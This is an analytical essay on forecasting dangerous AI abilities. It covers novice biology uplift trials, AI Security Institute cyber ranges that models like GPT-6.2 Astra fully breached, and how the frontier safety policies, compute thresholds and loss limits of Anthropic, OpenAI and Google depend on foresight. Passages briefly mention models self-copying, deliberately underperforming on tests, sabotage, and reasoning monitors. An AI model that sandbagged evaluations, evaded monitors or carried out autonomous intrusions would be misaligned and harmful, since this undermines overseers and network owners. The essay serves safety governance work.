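The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, but mainly because they overestimated the novices. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. People who know a technique well may forget how hard it is to learn, but the survey included only 17 virologists, so their larger error could be due to chance.

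Parry and colleagues' survey is also a rough check on the earlier warning sign. If experts meant their 2025 answers literally, their estimate of the risk should have risen fivefold after o3 matched the virologists. Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group some months later, and the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second also covers outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Still, experts seem to have found the score much less alarming once a model reached it than they did in advance.

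After Parry and colleagues' respondents saw the trial's results, their median estimate fell to 0.2%. That may have been sensible, but it could also be the start of a bad habit of discounting each warning sign as soon as it appears. The best protection is to say beforehand what result would change one's mind, as the respondents did. Their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast of the success rate with AI was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

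### Forecasting a company's own risk levels

AI Digest's survey at the turn of 2025 approached danger differently, by asking whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. Epoch AI reports the median probabilities:

| Risk area | Change in level | Forecast | Outcome by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
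| Acting autonomously | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

We can learn little from one forecast of 30%, but more from the reasons people gave. Many doubted that a model could help an expert invent a new kind of threat, which was one way to qualify for the high level. A model could also qualify by giving meaningfully better help to anyone with basic training, and they did not expect that either.

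Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models could help people with biology, but the laboratory trial makes that doubtful, at least for the models of mid-2025. A company may raise a risk level as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues say that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, which is a much weaker finding than showing that the models did help. Forecasters were scored on OpenAI's judgement of the evidence, and OpenAI could also change the categories, as it did with persuasion.

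### Breaking into networks

Hacking is easier to test than biology because a model can carry out the whole attack itself. Still, the survey's respondents underestimated progress in hacking too. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, the best score was 35% when they answered. They expected it to reach 62% by the end of 2025, but it reached 82%. Measured in log-odds, the gain was almost twice what they had expected.

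Few of the respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts had extrapolated from earlier scores. Many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores for fear of attracting scrutiny. Epoch AI counts this assumption, which was unrelated to the models' abilities, among the main reasons the forecasts were wrong.

A competition task tests one skill at a time. To find out whether models can combine such skills, the AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks called ranges. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended network. The attack on it has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model became the first to complete the attack, in April 2026. The model was still making progress when it reached the limit on computing,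 so the institute expected that a higher limit would have produced better results.

In December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for a much harder range. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

| Reported | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
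| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 that finished |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May result comes from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The increase from 3 successes in 10 attempts to 6 in 10 could be luck, but the later version also completed a second range in 3 of 10 attempts.

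The cyber range Zero Energy took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through it took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," in a post quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). His staff had tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023 and were probably as well placed as anyone outside the AI companies to predict how those skills would improve.

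The test still fell short of a real attack. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. An alert security team might have noticed and stopped the intrusion.

### Was there a warning in the trend?

The AI Security Institute had been tracking hacking ability by the length of the tasks that models could complete. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. At the first rate, the length grows 2.8-fold in a year, and at the second, 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

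The February estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, while the models attacking The Last Ones could use up to 100 million. A serious attacker could afford the larger amount, so the trend understated the danger. Nobody could use it to predict when models would defeat Zero Energy either, because nobody knew where that network belonged on the scale. According to Help Net Security, the institute cautioned that its data do not show when models will reach particular thresholds.

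Results for The Last Ones also include the average number of steps completed, a finer measure than whether a model finished the attack. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished but averaged 16 of the 32 steps, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22. Opus 4.6's average showed that a complete attack might not be far off, but it was harder to tell how far. If every step had been equally hard and each run had ended at its first failure, a model averaging 16 steps would have finished about one run in five. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs, which weakly suggests that a few steps were much harder than the rest.

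On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts. This may reflect a sudden jump in ability, but a moderate improvement at each step could have the same effect, because an attempt counts as a success only if the whole attack works. Astra's results are also consistent with a true success rate of only about 80%.

OpenAI had given outsiders some notice on 3 September, when its *Safety overview* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. Twenty months earlier, AI Digest's respondents were considering whether OpenAI's cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium. OpenAI revised its framework in between, so the levels may not match exactly, but few of those respondents probably expected the rating to rise so far so soon.

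Once an ability is known, it may be easier to predict when other models will match it, because forecasters no longer have to guess what the ability will be. If published models stay four to seven months behind, one of them will match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability between January and April 2027.

### Where the hacking skill came from

Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The AI Security Institute regards hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of such improvements, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

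Anthropic's account is plausible, since finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as fixing it. But outsiders cannot check it, and a company has some reason to prefer saying that it did not set out to build a hacking tool. The phrase "not explicitly trained" also leaves open how much of the model's coding practice involved security.

If the account is right, this is the clearest case so far of an unplanned dangerous AI ability. It resembles Schrader's insecticides more than Goodyear's rubber, because the developer was working on something else. People had still predicted the ability, though they misjudged how soon it would come. Developers and the institute had been testing for hacking skill for years, and AI Digest's respondents thought it more likely than not that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity level in 2025. People expected the ability because it is so close to coding,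 which everybody knew the companies were trying to improve.

When a dangerous skill grows along with general ability, a forecaster can use the trend in general benchmark scores as a guide, even if the developer never aims at the skill. This method would work much less well for a dangerous ability that isn't clearly related to general ability.

### The weakest link

A forecaster who starts from training inputs has to infer a benchmark score from them, then real ability from the score, then harm from the ability. People have often misjudged when models would reach a given score, but on Cybench and the virology test, as on most other AI benchmarks, they expected it too late. A forecaster who knows this can correct for it by predicting an earlier date.

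There is no such correction for what a score means in practice. Forecasters expected AI to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did, while the institute expected a hardened network to resist AI for longer than it did. The link between a model's score and what people can do with the model is the weakest of those tested, and it is weakest in biology, where a person has to do the work by hand. The link from ability to harm may be just as weak, but nobody can tell, because a few years without an epidemic would be consistent with a yearly risk of either 0.3% or 1.5%.

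Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to strengthen the link between scores and practical help. They express uplift as a ratio:

*U* = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it.

In the laboratory trial, *U* was 5.2/6.6, or about 0.8. If researchers measured *U* for several generations of models, they could fit a formula that predicts it from benchmark scores. A developer could then estimate the uplift from a new model within days, and run a full trial only if the estimate was worrying.

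There is currently too little trial data to fit a formula relating benchmark scores to how much models help novices. Hong and colleagues' trial was the largest of its kind, and its range of 0.24 to 2.62 would leave any fitted line very uncertain. A formula fitted to past models could also fail when a new model overcomes whatever had been stopping novices, which is when a warning would matter most. Trials are also slow. This one ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February, after the same companies had released stronger models. Hong and colleagues caution against using their figures to estimate the worst that the most capable models could do.

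## Where do safety policies depend on foresight?

Many leading AI companies manage the risk of severe harm through if-then commitments. They name a dangerous ability, test for it, and promise to have safeguards ready in time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared 12 companies' policies and found that eight included conditions for halting development.

This approach is appealing because a company can watch its test results and doesn't need to know when the ability will arrive. But it still has to judge in advance which abilities are dangerous, how far a model might improve between tests, and how long the safeguards will take to build. A company that gets any of these wrong could keep every promise and still release a dangerous model without enough protection.

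### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic has published every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders can follow how its promises changed. Anthropic (2023) modelled the first version loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's standards for handling dangerous microbes. The policy assigned more capable models to higher AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards. Models at the time were at level 2. Level 3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of the ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help.

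Before training a level-3 model, Anthropic would have to make the model's weights very hard for criminals to steal. If this security was not ready in time, Anthropic would pause training. It would release the model only if experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

The comparison with laboratories fails at the higher levels because biologists know which pathogens belong at the top biosafety level, but nobody had built the AI systems that would belong at level 4. Anthropic left level 4 undefined and promised to define it before training a level-3 model. For level 3, it chose the dangers it thought would appear first and expected to be able to test for, though it acknowledged that its tests would not be comprehensive.

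Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. The tests would give a warning while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level.

Suppose a model falls just short of setting off the warning. By the next test its effective computing power may have grown fourfold, which leaves a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 before it becomes dangerous. How much time that buys depends on the pace of progress, which was much faster than the biological anchors model had projected:

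| Yearly growth in effective computing power | Time to use up the whole margin (6×) | Time left after a late warning (1.5×) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (projected) | 17 months | 4 months |
| 10.7-fold (actual) | 9 months | 2 months |

A company that relied on the projection would have thought it had almost twice as much time as it did.

The table also assumes steady improvement. A new training method equivalent to more than a sixfold increase in computing power could move a model across the whole margin between two tests. Anthropic had emergency plans for such cases, but they would take effect only after the dangerous ability existed. If a model passed the dangerous level during training, staff would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. If a released model proved more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and review how existing customers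 used it.

### A margin that nobody could measure

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in a note on its updates page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step, which GPT-3's users had found useful four years earlier. In one field, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It had no way to predict such a margin with confidence, so it relied on rough judgement. Anthropic considered the danger small because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

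The company then dropped the sixfold margin and extended the three-month interval to six months, saying the shorter deadline had forced teams to keep running tests instead of improving them. This was reasonable, because a poor test that misses an ability will probably miss it again three months later. But a longer interval also leaves more time for an unexpected advance, and without a stated margin, outsiders could no longer tell how large an advance the policy allowed for.

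Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required testers to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". They also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next round of testing. Anthropic allowed for some later improvements, although it said that their effects were very difficult to estimate. The quoted wording excludes advances like step-by-step prompting, which was surprising and which anyone could use on a model that OpenAI had already released.

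### Safeguards before proof

The same version of the policy had a rule that partly made up for the missing margin. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed it. Anthropic first did so in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company requires level-3 safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released earlier that year, was still far enough below this threshold not to need them, but it had improved on related tasks. Anthropic therefore decided to have the safeguards ready for its next top model, even if that model turned out not to need them. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside testers said it performed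 differently in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the safeguards, so it released the model with them.

The main safeguard was a set of additional AI models that read users' questions and Opus 4's answers as they appeared and blocked a narrow range of dangerous information. Anthropic also limited how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes a large file of weights harder to steal.

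This is the policy's clearest success. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that the level-3 requirements might matter within a year or two, and it activated them after 20 months. It had named the danger in advance, seen test scores rise before they became alarming, and known roughly what protections to build. Opus 4 may not have needed them, since the laboratory trial found that AI models of that period gave novices no significant benefit. But the trial's results came out nine months after Opus 4 did, so waiting for them would have meant either delaying the model for a long time or releasing it unprotected.

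A company can also meet its deadline by lowering its safeguard requirements. In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the level-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees with privileged access to the weights. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that theft by a few insiders would add little to it. This argument is plausible, but a standard that the company can relax just before it takes effect is a weaker guarantee than it appears when first announced.

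### From thresholds to reports

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In announcing version 3, Anthropic (2026) said that thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. It had hoped that it would be clear when a model crossed one, and that it could use this to persuade governments and other companies to act. But models approached the thresholds without definitely crossing them. In biology, they passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. Yet passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high, and laboratory trials were too slow to settle the question.

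Anthropic also doubted that it could build the safeguards for higher levels by itself. It cited a RAND report that judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Governments had been slow to act, and if Anthropic paused alone, less careful competitors would set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that Anthropic could always revise its promises, although people could easily think they were binding.

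The new version keeps the thresholds but changes what Anthropic promises to do at them. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe. For the most capable models, Anthropic promises to delay its own work only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, and the delay would last until it can make that argument. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to match those safeguards.

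Two kinds of document have taken over much of the thresholds' role. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated targets for better safeguards, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Risk Reports, published every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's released models and its riskiest internal ones.

Reports make the company less dependent on identifying when a model crosses a threshold, but the roadmap also depends on a forecast. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the first roadmap included a forecast that AI might automate research as soon as early 2027, but scheduled a broad improvement in security for July 2027. If AI does automate research in early 2027, that improvement will come too late.

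### A threshold that kept changing

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining the threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling the rate of progress or merely doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress.

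Anthropic revised the definition again in July, in version 3.4, the latest *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considered here. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate of progress means growth of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the increase. If AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere, so that overall progress stays constant, the threshold has not been crossed.

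Even this more careful definition could leave it unclear whether the threshold has been met. METR recently estimated that progress has roughly doubled in speed. If Anthropic used the same baseline as METR, the central estimate would fall right on the threshold, and the interval would extend well to either side.

### The critics' replies

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund worried that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied the new version. A company that has to pause when it crosses a threshold has a reason to deny crossing it, and they thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to retain promises it would not keep. They also noted that its existing safeguards remained in place. However, Anthropic still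 sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides most of what to leave out of the public reports.

Mowshowitz is more critical, objecting that no step in the new process automatically stops a release and that Anthropic decides for itself whether its argument for safety is strong. He argues that a company that only has to convince itself can always do so if the release matters enough.

He also points out that a report every three to six months is slow when new models arrive about every two months. Anthropic partly addresses this objection by promising a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For an internal model that poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that the risks are greater. An ability that its staff fail to notice would therefore not trigger the deadline.

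Williams and Freund make a good case against keeping thresholds that nobody can judge, but that isn't a reason for Anthropic to have given up its preparations for a pause. In 2023 it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one. That would have helped with any unexpected danger, whether or not the policy listed it. Anthropic now says that it remains free to pause and would strongly consider it, but pausing will be more expensive if it hasn't prepared.

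Better reporting does not solve the problem of the safety margin either. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. That threshold concerns a model that could replace one of the world's few hundred leading weapons specialists. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the judgment but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. His doubt is reasonable, because testers may be able to show that today's model cannot replace such a specialist and still not know how close the next one will come.

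### Which dangers make the list

OpenAI has published the rules by which it chooses what to track. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last revised in April of that year, an ability gets a threshold only if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
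- The harm was not already possible with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

Three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI studies several others, including a model's ability to copy itself or to deliberately underperform on tests, but sets no thresholds for them.

The second criterion makes sense because a threshold is of little use without a test, but it also means that the dangers hardest to measure are the least likely to get a threshold.

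Persuasion was on OpenAI's list until this revision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would deal with it in other ways, such as investigating misuse and restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing. The framework's first version had a Critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. He accepts that much of the response to such a model has to come from society, but thinks OpenAI should still watch for one.

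Anthropic left persuasion off its list of dangerous capabilities in 2025 because it did not think the ability was well enough understood. Google, by contrast, has a threshold for harmful manipulation. Deciding what to list is therefore partly a matter of judgement, even for an ability that everyone has thought of.

Hacking is a stronger example. In 2025 Anthropic promised to keep assessing its models' hacking ability but set no threshold for it. In version 3 of the policy, it removed hacking without giving a reason. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think hacking unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Two months after version 3, Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, stood out for its hacking ability and completed the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. The policy had no threshold for this ability, though Anthropic can still manage the danger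 in other ways, since it describes the policy as only one part of its approach to safety.

### Progress between tests

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds set below the levels of ability that Google considers critical. They are meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. To set one, Google has to forecast how fast its models will improve.

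The invented hacking benchmark shows how an alert can fail if that forecast is wrong. Suppose the critical level is a score of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, and the next assessment is six months away. If the odds of success quadruple every year, they double in six months, so the alert should be set at odds of 9.5 to 1, a score of 90%. A model that scores 85% would not trigger it. But if progress then becomes twice as fast, the odds will quadruple in six months, and that model will reach 96% before the next assessment. Google would have needed to set the alert at 83% to catch it.

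Google says it may test more often or move the alert if the pace of progress makes its safety buffer too small. This is sensible, but someone has to recognise that the pace has changed, which is difficult in the first year of a faster trend. Google may also raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level.

In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, for risks that are significant but less severe. OpenAI likewise has two levels, High and Critical. Under its policy, by the time a model reaches High in self-improvement, OpenAI should have made significant progress on the safeguards it will need at Critical.

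OpenAI gives two signs that self-improvement has become Critical. The early sign is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The late sign is that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. At four weeks per generation, a company that waited three months to confirm the late sign would already have gone through about three generations, so anyone who needs a warning would have to rely on the early sign.

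### When the safeguards have to be ready

OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and also during development if the model reaches the Critical level. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models. In the framework, OpenAI said only that it would halt development until it had specified them. In April 2025, it had no way of knowing that it would need them less than 17 months later, when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking.

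Google DeepMind (2025) also says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards future models will need, so it may decide on them once a model reaches the relevant capability level. It says it applies some protections earlier, as part of ordinary development. Waiting lets Google respond to the actual threat, but any safeguard that takes months to build will then arrive months after the model reaches that level.

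| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, self-improvement | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
| Warning of a threshold | Regular reports, with extra analysis of much more capable models | Tests during development and before release, and a High level below Critical | Alert thresholds, which Google can adjust to the pace of progress |
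| Timing of safeguards | Level 3 already in place, stronger ones mostly recommended to the industry | Before release at High, during development at Critical | Some in advance, others possibly chosen at the threshold |

### Europe asks for dates

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have to make their forecasts explicit. The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each signatory has to define tiers of risk and estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies. The developer has to give its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties.

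Anthropic's first policy also called for forecasts before each training run, but only to inform its own leaders. Under the Code, regulators can see when a company expects to need its next safeguards and ask whether it has started building them. They could also compare the forecast dates with what happens and learn which companies' forecasts tend to be late. Past forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress more often than they overestimated it, so regulators would be wise to look at the early end of each range as well as the middle. Each date is still only an estimate of when a model will reach a tier that the developer has already defined.

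### An ability nobody listed

In 2025 Anthropic adopted the most demanding rule for dangers missing from its list, which required its testers to make a compelling case that they were not overlooking any threat that carried substantial risk. Nobody can do this with much confidence, because the case can only cover threats somebody has thought of. The Australian mousepox researchers would probably have passed such a review, since their project was about fertility. In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic instead promises to explain in each Risk Report how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess. That is easier to do honestly, and it lets outside readers point out what is missing.

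OpenAI reviews its categories periodically and whenever it learns something significant, and it can later set a threshold for an area it is studying. Google bases its critical levels on the main routes to severe harm that it can foresee, but says it keeps looking for other areas of risk and learns from how people use its models after release. The EU's Code also calls for open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour without a particular question in mind. Of these measures, open-ended testing is the most similar to how players of a text adventure found that GPT-3 could do better arithmetic.

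These measures could help a company notice an unlisted danger sooner, but none of them puts a safeguard in place beforehand. After noticing the ability, the company would have to agree that it was dangerous, design a test and build the protection. Anthropic took 20 months to go from defining level 3 to activating it. Until the protection was ready, the company would have to rely on safeguards designed for other dangers. The filters on Claude Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons, so they would not have stopped a different kind of attack.

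## Can a limit on compute or training loss catch advances that come another way?

A limit on computing power or pretraining loss applies regardless of what a model can do, so unlike a threshold for hacking, it can cover dangers that nobody has listed. But both quantities measure danger only indirectly, and a developer may find a way to give a model a dangerous ability without much change in either.

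### Why laws count operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. For the first stage of training a language model, a good estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. A developer can make this estimate before the model exists, but can't test its abilities until there is a model to test. Large training runs are also hard to hide. If a leading 2023 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 of them for three months.

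The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, but it can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold as methods improve.

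California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, explicitly including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law counts the computing power that a finished model uses to answer questions.

### The same ability for fewer operations

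Sara Hooker, who described the hardware lottery, argued in a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to capture. In one of her examples, the 2024 model Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with more than twenty times as many parameters. The smaller model was trained on far more text, which narrowed the gap in compute, but by the formula above its training still took only about a fifth as many operations.

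Better methods therefore make a fixed compute threshold less effective over time. The retrospective on the biological anchors model found that algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. If a legislature cut its threshold tenfold today, the new threshold would by then cover only the abilities that the old one covers now.

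On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on his statement, adds that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, notes that his figure includes post-training. A reader replied that because McCandlish said "most", the largest models could still have used more.

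The post also points out a problem for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. By the same arithmetic, 10²⁵ operations need only about 3,200 chips running for three months, and far more organisations could assemble that many unnoticed.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, raises a different objection. He argues that developers have moved much of their effort to work that a training threshold hardly captures. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how OpenAI made the first stage of training about ten times larger for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired the model. Models such as o1 and o3 instead came from applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to a model that had already been through the first stage.

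Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of total training compute, so it had a lot of room to grow. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁴ operations on the first stage of training and 1% as many on reinforcement learning. It can increase the reinforcement learning elevenfold and stay just under the European threshold. Compute used at answer time is not counted at all. A model that computes for longer before answering can match a larger one that answers at once, so its ability depends partly on how much its user is willing to pay.

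Defenders of compute thresholds, such as the policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, accept much of this. They see compute as a first filter that spares small developers and picks out the models that deserve proper tests. This is a good answer to the complaint that a large model may be harmless, since the tests will show that, but it answers Hooker and Ord less well because a model below the threshold may never be tested. According to McCandlish, reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold has already left one incident, involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, outside the rules. The Commission's power to add models helps, but the Commission must first learn that a model is unusually capable, and by then the main advantage of counting operations is gone.

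### Loss and perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on how well training has worked instead of how much went into it. He published the essay on 22 November, along with the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5.

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

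Take an invented text of three tokens and two models that try to predict it:

| Model | Probabilities given to the correct tokens | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 50%, 25%, 40% | 1.00 | 2.71 |
| Stronger | 50%, 50%, 40% | 0.77 | 2.15 |

For the weaker model, the three logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92, which average 1.00.

The real figures are close to these. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 47%. OpenAI measures the loss on its internal code, which it keeps out of the training data.

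### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and he expects more of them when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be and says "we may not be testing for them today". He therefore wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* and notes that OpenAI staff quickly said it was not yet a specific proposal.

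A limit on training loss directly addresses abilities that nobody has listed. It also corrects one fault of a compute threshold, because a better pretraining algorithm lowers the loss even if the number of operations stays the same. This advantage matters more if AI systems take over the search for better algorithms.

OpenAI's data also show that a limit could quickly become urgent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published figures, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Ord's concern that the shape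 of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, although OpenAI says its test contains little text.

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not be enough to predict what a model can do at that loss. Yudkowsky, the critic of the biological anchors model, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The apparent link between a loss of 0.76 and solving open mathematical problems is uncertain, because the models that solved them had also received a great deal of post-training. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is best read as a range in which to be careful, because nobody knows whether a danger lies there.

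### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index from Epoch AI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) report the same figures:

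| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
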